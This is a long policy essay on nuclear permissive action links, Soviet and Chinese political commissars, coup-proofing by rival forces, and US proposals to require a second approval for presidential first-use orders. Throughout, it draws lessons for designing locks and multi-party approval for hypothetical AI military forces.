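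The following May his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options in a memo that survives with the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before. It could stop a single psychotic individual, or satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control. It could also keep American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle, or keep a weapon useless even after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it. He thought existing precautions already partly achieved the first. He wrote that fully achieving the last would require developing weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to get past the lock.

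The equipment available in 1962 was more modest. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that were hard to refit would get a mechanical combination lock over the arming plug's socket as an interim measure. Wiesner had nothing to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that the Army might deploy far forward.

He estimated the cost of five programs. The cheapest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. It would cost $2.9 million and be finished in June 1963. The broadest covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO forces, including those for American troops and for carrier aircraft in European waters. It would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the broadest program in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM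 160) and told the Atomic Energy Commission to study more advanced locks. Congress had worried mainly about allies, but Kennedy's order applied equally to weapons that only Americans handled.

### What won over the generals

The armed services strongly opposed PALs because, according to Bellovin, they resented the suggestion that the American military could not be trusted and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Bellovin reports that the device was first called a "prohibited action link," and officials seem to have hoped that "permissive" would be better received.

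Wiesner said the equipment was simple, and he believed people generally agreed that it would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. He conceded that a weapon would not work if its number failed to arrive from headquarters, which he called a problem of communication and management. He thought any place that could receive an order to fire could also receive a number.

The generals accepted the locks because they made it safer to keep nuclear weapons near the front. Nuclear artillery and short-range missiles are of little use far behind the lines, but near the front a Soviet advance could overrun them, or a junior officer could fire one in desperation. Neither the Soviets nor the officer could use a locked weapon. Commanders could also scatter locked weapons in a crisis to make them harder to destroy, without giving up control over their use. The locks therefore made it easier to deploy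 nuclear weapons widely. Key requirements for AI forces might have a similar effect if legislatures that would refuse to fund a large unlocked force agreed to fund a large locked one.

Installation took far longer than Wiesner had scheduled, although the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put it ahead of other work. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's permission. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the Secretary of Defense learned that many American battlefield weapons had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. As late as 1981, about half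 of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks. Wiesner had proposed these locks only as a stopgap, at least for some bombs.

The Navy stayed outside the scheme even longer, although NSAM 160 formally covered the bombs of carrier aircraft in European waters. It had a better case than the other services, because a weapon is unlikely to be captured from a ship at sea and no foreign troops handle it there. Submarines may also be hard to reach. Bellovin notes that the extremely low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines carries about one bit a minute, so a 12-digit code, or about 40 bits, would take some 40 minutes to arrive. The Navy relied on procedures that involved several keys and most of the crew. By 1997 it had added a coded control to its submarine missiles.

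### From combination locks to Category F

The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes PALs as supplements to the administrative controls on nuclear weapons. The locks were used in addition to guards and two-person rules. (The 1975 date comes from the archive and must be too early, since the document mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.) Published descriptions give the following types, though they disagree on some details and skip from type D to type F.

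| Type | Code | Features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combination lock | 3 digits at first, later 4 or 5 | Later versions let two people each hold half of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; the crew enters the code with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; the crew of some aircraft can enter the code from the cockpit; later models limit the number of tries |
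| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disable the weapon; possibly just a late model of Category B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, some of which unlock chosen groups of weapons while others serve for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a microprocessor |

A Category D lock accepts group codes, which let a headquarters release a chosen group of weapons with a single message and leave the others locked. Previously, a headquarters that used a separate code for each weapon had to send 50 codes to release 50 weapons, and one that used a shared code could not release a single weapon without releasing them all.

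A lock that shuts down after a few wrong tries makes guessing the code nearly hopeless, so there is little to gain from going from four digits to twelve, even though this raises the number of possible codes from ten thousand to a trillion. It was harder for the designers to stop an intruder who tampered with the weapon instead of guessing the code. They had attached the first PALs to the weapon's circuitry, but later they buried the lock deep inside, so that nobody could get to it without taking the weapon apart.

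In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and set out to design a weapon that tampering would disable. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In Categories D and F, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock leaves the weapon inoperative until the factory rebuilds it. This addresses the last and hardest of Wiesner's aims. A foreign government that has seized a weapon has its own laboratories and months to work on the lock, compared with minutes for a rogue crew. A longer code would not delay that government for long if the lock were easy to reach.

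The strongest public assurances about PALs come from people close to the program, and outsiders cannot check them. One weapons designer compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end." Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, concludes that nobody appears able to bypass a Category F PAL, but adds that he really hopes the locks work as advertised. An admiral who testified to Congress in 1976 said only that PALs reduce the probability of an unauthorized detonation.

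### Eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear codes concerns a lock on Minuteman missiles that many writers call a PAL, though strictly speaking it is not one. Blair and colleagues explain that crews unlock the PAL in a missile warhead before fitting the warhead to the missile. After that, the lock in the story, which has a separate code, controls whether the missile will accept a launch command.

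Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson (2018) in *Q&A*. Thirty years later he asked Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, about the Minuteman locks. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential. According to Blair (2004) in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, he then told McNamara that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but set them all to zeros. The launch checklist required crews to check that the panel showed only zeros. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged." Blair believed the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock delaying an authorized one.

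McNamara may have remembered the history as simpler than it was. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials were still putting off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles until they had a feasibility report.

When the story spread in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM." But Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser as saying he had more than one source for the claim that the launch code was the same at every Minuteman site.

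In a 2015 reply, Blair relied on Air Force documents. According to a Minuteman manual in force in June 1973, the eight code switches would normally be set to 00000000, and a picture showed them at that setting. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch to "enable" but none for entering a code. A manual from March 1978 has a different normal setting and a new step, "insert unlock code." The change came with the decision to allow naps, and the command's official history for 1977 confirms that until then each capsule had an "independent launch capability."

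These documents show that Blair was right on the main point, though the Air Force's sentence may still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missiles, so the zeros may have been only a panel setting that released a different code stored in the equipment. This would have made no difference to a crew that wanted to launch without permission, because before 1977 it needed nothing from outside to enable its missiles. The remaining obstacles were the second officer in the capsule and the vote of a second capsule's crew.

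If Blair is right about the motive, the organization that the lock was meant to restrain also chose its setting, and nobody above it checked. A lock with its code on the panel looked the same from Washington as a working one. Any scheme for AI forces would need someone outside the armed forces to test that the machines stay inactive when a key is missing, and to keep testing after installation.

### Who held the codes

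The President's card only proves who he is, so other people have to keep the codes that unlock weapons. Bellovin describes the PAL codes as moderately widely distributed in encrypted form, with copies at Air Force bases. The always/never rule again explains why. If only one or two headquarters held the codes, an enemy could paralyze the whole force by destroying those headquarters, but each additional copy gives more people a chance to misuse the codes.

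Wiesner recognized in 1962 that the lock did not determine who would control it. He wrote that the numbers "could be held at any echelon of command." In an emergency, the American custodian beside the weapon could have the number, and the weapon would then be as ready for use as it was without a lock, and no more tightly controlled.

PALs certainly gave the center more control over its subordinates. Bellovin quotes a general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, and used to worry that Power was not stable and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, writes that President Truman first claimed the decision on nuclear use largely to guard against overzealous generals. She adds that this was realistically the only way to guard against them before locks existed. PALs backed the President's claim with a physical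 lock, at least where he had not given commanders permission in advance.

Permissive action links did nothing to restrain the President. Six months after signing NSAM 160, Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason why the decision to use nuclear weapons should be the President's and that "history had given him this power." Everyone in the American forces who holds an unlock code belongs to a chain of command that ends with the President, and nobody in it has a right to withhold a code because the order is unwise. Splitting a combination between two people does not change this if both answer to the same commander.

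A PAL divides control only when the code and the weapon belong to different institutions, as they did for the allied aircraft in Germany and Turkey. The United States could withhold the code, the ally could refuse to fly, and neither could use the bomb alone. This closely resembled the two-key arrangement for Thor missiles in Britain.

An arming plug divided control in a similar way inside the United States. In January 1969, state National Guard units manned more than half of the country's active air defenses, which included nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) records that Guard soldiers could not have custody of the warheads because they were not Defense Department employees. A federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug, which the warheads needed to work. The state troops had the missiles, but the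 federal air defense command directed operations.

The designers of PALs could have given a code to Congress or a court without changing the hardware. The choice not to do so was political, but it also avoided a practical problem, because a legislator with half a code would have had to be reachable within minutes at any hour.

### A warhead and a force in daily use

Several features of PALs would suit AI forces. Machines could stay inactive by default, so they would remain off if a message were lost or a key holder were absent. Group codes would let key holders release one unit for one task while the rest stayed locked, and training codes would let crews practice without releasing anything. Tamper response would also matter, because a commander planning a coup would have the machines in his own depots and plenty of time to tamper with them.

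The lock could be hardware instead of software that the AI system could alter. *'World's smallest combination lock' promises to foil even the best computer hacker* describes a device that uses tiny gears to protect computers. Sandia, the laboratory that developed it, also helped develop the first PALs. A random guess has a one in a million chance of opening the lock, and after one wrong try the device shuts down until its owner resets it. On a military robot, whoever counted as the owner would therefore also have to act before the lock could be opened after a wrong try.

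Key holders would also need a way to revoke permission. For missiles this is slow, because people have to carry the new codes to each base and submarine. Machines in radio contact could receive new codes in seconds, and permissions could expire automatically after a set time. In war, however, an enemy could then disarm the force by jamming the radio until its permissions expired. Without expiry, a unit that had lost contact, or that its commander had deliberately cut off, would keep its last permission indefinitely.

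The biggest difference is how often the lock has to open. A nuclear warhead can stay locked for its whole service life and still deter, but a drone has to be unlocked to patrol, carry supplies and train, perhaps every day. If 1,000 drones each flew once a day and every flight needed approval from two outside key holders, each holder would have to approve 365,000 flights a year. Nearly all would be routine, and the holders could hardly examine any of them. Within months they would probably ask for a way to approve flights automatically, and the armed forces would be glad to supply one. Strategic Air Command apparently found locks too much trouble even though it never expected to open them outside a war.

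Approving periods or missions would be more practical. The holders might release a brigade for a month of border patrol within a stated area. They could consider such a request carefully, and this arrangement would resemble the two-year limit on army funding more than a two-person rule. But the commander could then use the brigade for a month without further approval, so the protection would depend on whether the machines could enforce the limits on area and task as well as time. A PAL only compares numbers and never has to determine whether an officer is using a weapon for its stated purpose.

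Locking only the weapons would cut the number of approvals sharply, but robots that were free to move could still surround a parliament.

Tamper response also becomes harder in daily use. A warhead spends most of its life sealed, and the government can tolerate sending an occasional disabled one back to the factory. Drones crash, take fire and constantly need new parts and software. A sensitive lock would disable many of them by mistake, and an enemy might learn to trigger it on purpose. Making the lock more tolerant would require giving mechanics and programmers access, and whoever approved their repairs and updates would become a key holder, even without being legally designated as one.

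Bellovin advises computer security engineers to find the one path that every use must take and block it. Nuclear weapons suit this approach because nobody can easily replace what lies behind the lock. But much of a drone is ordinary hardware, so a commander with his own workshops could swap a locked controller for an unlocked one. A lock on AI forces would therefore have to protect something the machines cannot work without and the army cannot make itself, possibly the AI model or the specialized chips that run it.

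## Political commissars and rival forces as divided command

In 1918 the Soviet government began requiring a political commissar to countersign everyday orders throughout its army. It dropped and restored this requirement several times before abandoning it in 1942, and China's army still uses a version of it. Other rulers have instead divided their forces so that one armed body can stop another.

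### The commissar's signature

The Bolsheviks needed experienced officers for their new Red Army, and most of those in Russia had served the Tsar. Trotsky, who built the army, later explained in *The Red Army on a Peace Footing* (1923) that the revolutionaries knew nothing about soldiering, while the soldiers knew little about the revolution or did not care to learn. The government therefore paired commanders with political commissars, whom it picked for their loyalty.

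In April 1918, Trotsky set out the rules for commissars in a decree (*Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*, 1918). A commissar received the same reports and dispatches as the commander, was present for all his work and countersigned his orders. Under the decree, an order from a Military Council, which was a collective command, was valid only if at least one commissar had signed it along with the military members.

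The commissar's signature certified only that an order had an operational purpose, not a counterrevolutionary one. If he thought an attack was badly planned, he had to let it go ahead and report his doubts to the council above. He could countermand an order only if he had grounds to suspect treason. The commander alone answered for the result of the battle. Once the commissar had signed, he had to make sure the troops obeyed the order to the letter, and he faced dismissal and prosecution if he knowingly allowed disobedience.

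This was a sensible way to use an approver who was not a soldier. A legislature or court that had to approve the actions of AI forces would have the same trouble judging tactics, and it could reasonably ask only whether someone was turning the force against the state. But an order to move a regiment toward the capital reads much the same whatever its purpose. The commissar worked beside the commander and read his dispatches, so he had a better chance of recognizing that purpose than a Minuteman deputy, who sees only a code.

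Troops were physically able to obey an order that lacked the second signature, so the rule worked only if they knew about it and cared. The decree also declared the commissar's person inviolable and an assault on him an extremely serious crime, which suggests that the government expected some commanders to attack commissars.

The commissar was not independent of the government either. The Council of People's Commissars, the Soviet cabinet, appointed the commissars on the Supreme Military Council, and Trotsky sat in the cabinet while chairing the military council. The second signature could restrain an officer but was never meant as a check on the government's leaders.

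### Removal and return

By 1923 Trotsky regarded dual command as temporary. He wanted commissars to learn soldiering and young commanders to learn political work, until one person could do both jobs. He also needed to cut staff in an army that had shrunk as far as it could. But he warned against haste and denied rumors that the commissars would soon disappear. Over the rest of the 1920s the army moved toward one-man command, under which a commander could issue orders without a countersignature.

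Dual command returned under a statute of August 15, 1937, two months after a closed court had condemned Marshal Tukhachevsky and seven other senior officers to death for a plot that did not exist. Over the next two years the army discharged more than 30,000 of its leaders, and the political police arrested thousands. Whitewood (2012), in *The Red Army and the Terror*, argues that Stalin acted late and from weakness, because he wrongly believed that foreign agents had infiltrated the army. Historians have usually seen the purge as a grab for total power. The return of the commissars fits Whitewood's reading, since a government that distrusted its officers would have reason to want commissars. Defense Commissar Voroshilov's public explanation was that a modern commander was too busy with combat training to do without one.

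Three years later, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) reversed this policy, restoring one-man command and giving each commander a deputy for political affairs. The official reason was that commissars had completed their basic tasks and commanders had grown much stronger in recent years, which was an odd claim so soon after the purge. The Winter War against Finland, which had ended five months earlier, probably mattered more. The political scientist Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, uses it as an example of an army that fought very poorly and still won.

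The Soviet Union brought back commissars less than four weeks after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), the war had made commanders' work more complicated and required political workers to share the military burden, as they had in the Civil War. The commissar's job was now quite different from the one Trotsky had described. He bore full responsibility for military tasks "equally with the commander" and had to keep rigid control over how the unit carried out the high command's orders. A commissar with those duties has little reason to hold up an order from above, because his job is to make sure the unit carries it out.

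The Soviet Union abolished its military commissars for the last time on October 9, 1942. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) traced the system to "a certain distrust" of the old officers, which a new generation of commanders had overcome in battle. Keeping the commissars could begin to hinder command of the troops. Many had learned enough about war to take commands of their own, and the rest received ordinary military ranks. Political officers stayed on as deputies, and one was aboard the submarine B-59 twenty years later.

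The Soviet leadership changed the rule on commissars' signatures four times in little more than five years, each time by decree. The commissars had no say in whether orders needed their signature. The leadership's fears explain these changes better than battlefield needs do, because the leadership restored the second signature in the summer of 1941, when commanders had the least time to wait for one.

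### Party committees in China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Communist Party, which modeled the army's political officers on the Soviet commissars. *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026) describes how the system works from the regiment up. The commander and the commissar are equals, and neither decides major matters alone. Those decisions go to the standing committee of the unit's Party committee, usually five or six people, with the commissar as secretary and the commander as his deputy. The commander then carries out the military side of the decision and the commissar the political side.

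A US Army paper, T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), adds that the committee votes and that the commander and political officer are both supposed to accept the result. The staff drafts a plan, the committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the Party, and the commander gives final approval. The two officers also report through separate chains. Lim writes that the political officer contributes to the commander's performance review. T2COM denies this, though it agrees that he reports on the commander's loyalty.

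In an emergency, an officer may decide alone and report to the committee afterward. Lim says the commander has this power, while T2COM says either the commander or the commissar does. The exception answers the complaint that committees are too slow for combat, but Lim concedes that the definition of an emergency may be too vague. An officer planning a coup would certainly claim an emergency, and the committee would review his decision too late to stop him. If a rule requiring separate approval before AI forces act allowed emergency exceptions, someone other than the commander would need to declare the emergency.

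Lim thinks critics exaggerate the drawbacks of shared command. He argues that most military decisions are not urgent and that Western commanders already consult their staffs, lawyers and diplomatic advisers. T2COM, by contrast, warns that disagreements between the commander and the commissar can paralyze a unit, and it recommends that American forces try to slow the committees down further in a war. T2COM also reports that the PLA is looking at AI to speed up its decisions. It is hard to say how much the committees slow decisions, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

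The two careers also overlap. Many political officers began on the command track, and one analysis found that three former commissars of the Chinese air force later commanded it. This makes the commissar better able to judge a military order than Trotsky's revolutionaries were, but probably also less of an outsider. ORCA's *Xi Jinping's Control over the PLA* argues that commissars have reason to help commanders hide wrongdoing, because both hope for promotion, and that anticorruption investigators have caught as many commissars as other officers.

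### Guards, police and militias

Political scientists call the other method counterbalancing. A ruler sets up a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia outside the regular military chain of command. The army takes its orders as before, without anyone having to countersign them, and the division matters only when one force moves against the government.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether rulers can prevent coups by counterbalancing the military with rival forces, using new data on state security forces over time and sixteen case studies. The dataset behind her later book covers 100 countries, according to the podcast New Books Network. She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but no less frequent. She also found that creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

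A hypothetical calculation shows how the two effects can offset each other. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, which is close to the historical rate. The ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is then 2%. If a new guard force cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 6% in its first year, the risk falls only to 1.8%. It later drops to 1.2% if attempts return to their old level. The ruler is safer even in the first year, but the country faces a greater chance of fighting in the capital that year.

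The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* summarizes the fuller evidence in De Bruin's 2020 book. She finds that new militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, but she finds no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarized police. Ghana's army still overthrew Kwame Nkrumah despite the presidential guard he had created, while Sierra Leone and Cuba, where the new forces were paramilitary police, fared better. An armed counterweight also makes a coup more likely to grow into a civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but a coup attempt there in 1965 led to civil war.

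De Bruin acknowledges a weakness in her finding on coup attempts. Rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create new forces, so the threat of a coup may lead to the new forces rather than the reverse. Her finding on coup success seems more reliable, because she also checked whether the military's strength could explain it and found only weak correlations.

De Bruin's most useful finding for AI forces concerns why coups fail. Separate forces might make a coup hard to plan, since their leaders rarely meet and plotters cannot easily sound them out. Their members might also resist a coup because they expect the new regime to disband them. De Bruin compared twelve failed coups with four successful ones and found that resistance mattered much more than difficulties in planning.

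Among rival AI forces, the incentive De Bruin describes would apply only to the human commanders, because machines have no jobs to lose. If a government bought its military AI from several suppliers, a plotter would have more systems to gain control of or disable, but the systems would have no stake in the outcome unless someone trained them to resist. The incentive also matters for key holders, since one who would lose office if the plot succeeded is a better safeguard than one who could expect to keep it.

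### What political control costs in battle

*The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) suggests that how well an army fights depends more on the kind of political interference it faces than on the amount. Talmadge examines four things that political leaders control: promotions, training, command arrangements and the flow of information. Armies fight badly when leaders promote for loyalty alone, restrict training, move decisions up to the capital and keep officers from talking to one another. She expects regimes that face serious coup threats to adopt these kinds of practices.

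Her dissertation tests the argument on two pairs of evenly matched enemies, North and South Vietnam and Iran and Iraq. All four governments intervened heavily in their armies. South Vietnam intervened badly and its army performed poorly, except for the 1st Division, which its leaders treated differently and which fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) shows that Iraqi troops became quite effective late in the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein, who ruled throughout the war, saw the threat differently and changed the way he ran the army.

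Requiring a countersignature need not ruin an army's performance in battle. China's army was under close Party control when it fought very well against the United States in 1950 and against India in 1962, and also when it did badly in Vietnam in 1979. A commissar in the same headquarters delays an order less than an official in the capital would, and the decision stays with people who can see the battle. The Red Army's failures early in the Second World War do not settle whether dual command causes defeat, because the purge had removed many of its best officers at about the same time that dual command returned.

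Dividing the forces also causes problems in battle. Iran never properly combined its old regular army with its new revolutionary forces, and its leaders credited the revolutionaries with successes that the regulars had won. Counterbalancing does not interfere when an officer gives an order, but it may make the army less effective when two forces that distrust each other have to fight side by side.

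### Two signatures, one ruler

Commissars have a respectable record as protection against generals. The Red Army did not overthrow the Party in the years of dual command, and China's army has never done so either. It is hard to know how much credit the commissars deserve, since the Soviet political police also watched the officers.

Political commissars offer no protection against the ruler. In China, Xi Jinping has spent more than a decade strengthening the Chairman Responsibility System, which concentrates military authority in the chairman of the Central Military Commission, a post he holds. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* reports that the commission's work rules require the chairman's approval for troop operations and for the appointment or removal of senior officers, and his signature on every document issued in the commission's name. A commander and a commissar may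 each refuse a colleague's improper order, but Xi can replace both if they refuse his.

China's top command was once more divided. From 2002 to 2004 Jiang Zemin chaired the commission while Hu Jintao led the Party, and different men held the two posts for over a third of the three decades before Xi. This left the Party leader without sole command of the army, but it was not multi-party authorization, because neither man needed the other's signature to move troops. Xi's doctrine rejects splitting the posts because it creates a second center of power.

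In January 2026 the army's newspaper accused two members of the commission, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, of "seriously trampling on" the chairman's system. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that the Party expelled them in September. The charges included disloyalty and corruption, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). After 33 more expulsions in October, only two of the commission's seven seats were filled, according to Mann's *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). Xi holds one, and Zhang Shengmin, who led the purges, holds the other. Wright's *China’s Military Purges Accelerate* (2026) notes that Zhang Shengmin used to be a political commissar.

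## Proposals for a second approval of the President's nuclear order

Requiring a commissar's signature restrained officers but not the ruler. Since the early 1970s, American scientists, lawyers and legislators have proposed requiring a second approval for the President's order to use nuclear weapons, at least when the United States would be the first side in a war to use them.

The President currently needs no one's consent to order a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains that he may take advice from any, all or none of the advisers on the call and that, contrary to widespread belief, the Secretary of Defense does not confirm the order. Officials who distrusted a president have had to improvise. According to Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021), Defense Secretary James Schlesinger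 asked military officers near the end of Nixon's presidency to check with him first if Nixon ordered a launch. Schlesinger had no clear legal authority to make this request.

### A committee of Congress

In 1972 Senator J. William Fulbright tried to bar the President from using nuclear weapons without Congress's explicit permission, except in response to a nuclear attack or the irrevocable launch of one. The Senate rejected his amendment by 68 votes to 10. The idea had come from the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group. Its director, Jeremy Stone, later proposed a quicker procedure in *Common Ground* (Stone 1984), under which a small committee of Congress would have to approve any first use.

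Stone was thinking of a war in Europe, where the United States had long threatened to answer a Soviet conventional attack with nuclear weapons. He accepted that the President must be able to retaliate alone against a nuclear attack. But turning a conventional war nuclear could lead to the destruction of the United States within hours. He argued that this amounted to starting a new war, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

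His group had drafted a bill in 1975. It would have required the President to get the consent of a majority of a 14-member committee before using nuclear weapons, so long as nobody else had used them. The committee would consist of the party leaders in both houses and the senior member from each party on five relevant committees. Eight members could therefore give permission, and they could meet in secret. The committee could only allow or refuse a strike that the President asked for. Congress could suspend the requirement in a declaration of war.

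Before passing on a launch order, the Secretary of Defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would ask the Secretary of State whether the committee had voted yes. Stone called this "in effect a two-key system." The Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) claims that the system would physically prevent the President from breaking the law unless he persuaded both secretaries to join him. That claim is too strong, because the draft gave the committee control over authorizing a launch but none of the codes that unlock weapons, and under today's procedure an order can reach the crews without passing through the Secretary of Defense.

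### Two cabinet officers

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its first hearing on nuclear launch authority in 41 years. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told senators that officers must refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked about a president who ignored a lawyer's advice that a strike was illegal, Kehler said he would tell the President he was not ready to proceed. When pressed on what would happen next, he answered, "Well, I don't know" (Betts and Waxman, *The President and the Bomb*, 2018).

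Within days of the hearing, Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, had already proposed in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017) that two officials certify any order for first use. The Secretary of Defense would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it definitely came from the President, and the Attorney General would certify that it was legal. Either could designate someone else to do this. The requirement would not apply when the United States was under attack. Betts and Waxman hoped the executive branch would adopt the procedure itself, but thought Congress could impose it.

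The certificates were meant to secure the President's control as well as limit it. Officers might otherwise carry out an order that nobody had thought through, or refuse a proper one because they doubted it or found it immoral, which would damage civilian control. Under the procedure, officers would know they had to obey a certified order and would have firm legal grounds to refuse an uncertified one. The procedure would also make it harder for a hacker or an unhinged aide to insert a false order.

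Major Hering asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. Certification by the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General would have given him part of an answer, since he could have assumed that a lawyer had reviewed the order. But the Secretary would certify only that the order came from the President, and a reckless order from the real President is valid. The Attorney General would judge only whether the order was legal, and the Justice Department has taken a broad view of presidential power. *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan 2017), a memorandum for Congress, quotes a 2001 Justice Department opinion that the method and timing of a military response to terrorism were "for the President alone" to decide. The department later said that some of its opinions from that period did not necessarily reflect its current views. An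 Attorney General who still agreed with the 2001 opinion would rarely find a reason to refuse.

### A declaration of war

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced versions of a simpler bill since 2016. The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would bar the government from spending money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized such a strike in the declaration. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War. Mulligan, analyzing the similar 2017 version, notes that the looser authorizations behind the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq would not be enough. The bill would therefore come close to banning first use, though Congress could lift the ban.

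The bill's definition of first use has changed. In the 2017 version, a strike counted as first use unless the President had determined that an enemy had launched a nuclear strike first, so he could decide for himself whether the limit applied. The 2025 version closes this loophole by requiring the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to both confirm to him that a nuclear strike has taken place. But read literally, it would forbid the President to launch on warning, before enemy warheads landed, or to retaliate if either official had died in the attack and nobody had the authority to confirm it in his place.

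According to Jacobson, Bruce Blair worried instead that during a long war, a president might make an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons years after Congress had declared war. The requirement of express authorization mostly addresses this, because an ordinary declaration of war would not permit a nuclear strike. Blair's worry would apply only if Congress had authorized nuclear use at the start of the war and then could not or would not withdraw that authorization.

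Markey introduced the Senate bill on January 22, 2025, with six co-sponsors, and Lieu introduced the House version a day later. By mid-2026 neither had moved beyond referral to committee, according to the tracking sites Congress Docket and wtfvote.us. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Interest in the subject has continued, though. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*, reported in November that more than 200 organizations had asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

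### Whom the key holders answer to

| Proposal | Who must approve | Who can remove them | What they decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stone | A majority of 14 members of Congress | Voters and, for committee posts, their own colleagues | Whether to permit first use |
| Betts and Waxman | The Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General | The President | Whether the order is authentic and whether it is lawful |
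| Markey and Lieu | Both houses of Congress | Voters | Whether a declared war may include first use |

If an official refused to approve the order under the Betts-Waxman procedure, the president could dismiss that official and turn to a successor. In October 1973, Nixon ordered his Attorney General to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The Attorney General and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening.

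Requiring two cabinet signatures would still provide some protection. The Senate confirms both officials, and dismissing one takes time, during which a president acting in anger might calm down. News that an Attorney General had just been fired over a nuclear order would also alarm everyone further down the chain of command. But the same president would have chosen both officials, so they might not decide independently. The procedure would protect better against an impostor or an impulsive president than against one who had planned ahead and appointed people who would approve the order.

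Stone's plan has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the President can also dismiss the Secretary of State, who reports the committee's vote. A secretary could misreport the vote, although up to 14 members of Congress would know the real result. At the lawyers' conference on Stone's plan, the foreign policy scholar Alton Frye argued that legislators would be less prone to groupthink than advisers "who serve at the whim of the President." He conceded that they might still encourage a president instead of restraining him.

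### The commander-in-chief objection

Opponents of all three plans can appeal to the clause that makes the President Commander in Chief. According to Mulligan, the main argument is that choosing weapons is part of deciding how to defeat an enemy. The lawyer Robert Turner compared a law against using a weapon already in the arsenal to a law moving a unit from one hill to another. Senator Jacob Javits raised a similar doubt with Fulbright in 1972, saying that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but that once it had supplied one, the decision to use it might belong to the President. Another objection to the Betts-Waxman plan is that requiring a subordinate's consent could undermine the President's place at the top of the military.

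Defenders reply that the Constitution lets Congress raise armies and make rules for them. They argue that if Congress may refuse to build a nuclear weapon, it may also build one on condition that the President does not use it first. At the 1985 conference, which the Federation of American Scientists recorded, the law professor Allan Ides asked whether Congress could pay for a new missile and order it kept in storage. John Norton Moore, the plan's main critic there, did not know, but he thought the defenders' argument would justify too much. Congress could also refuse to raise an army, he reasoned, yet nobody thinks a committee could therefore decide which hill the army should attack.

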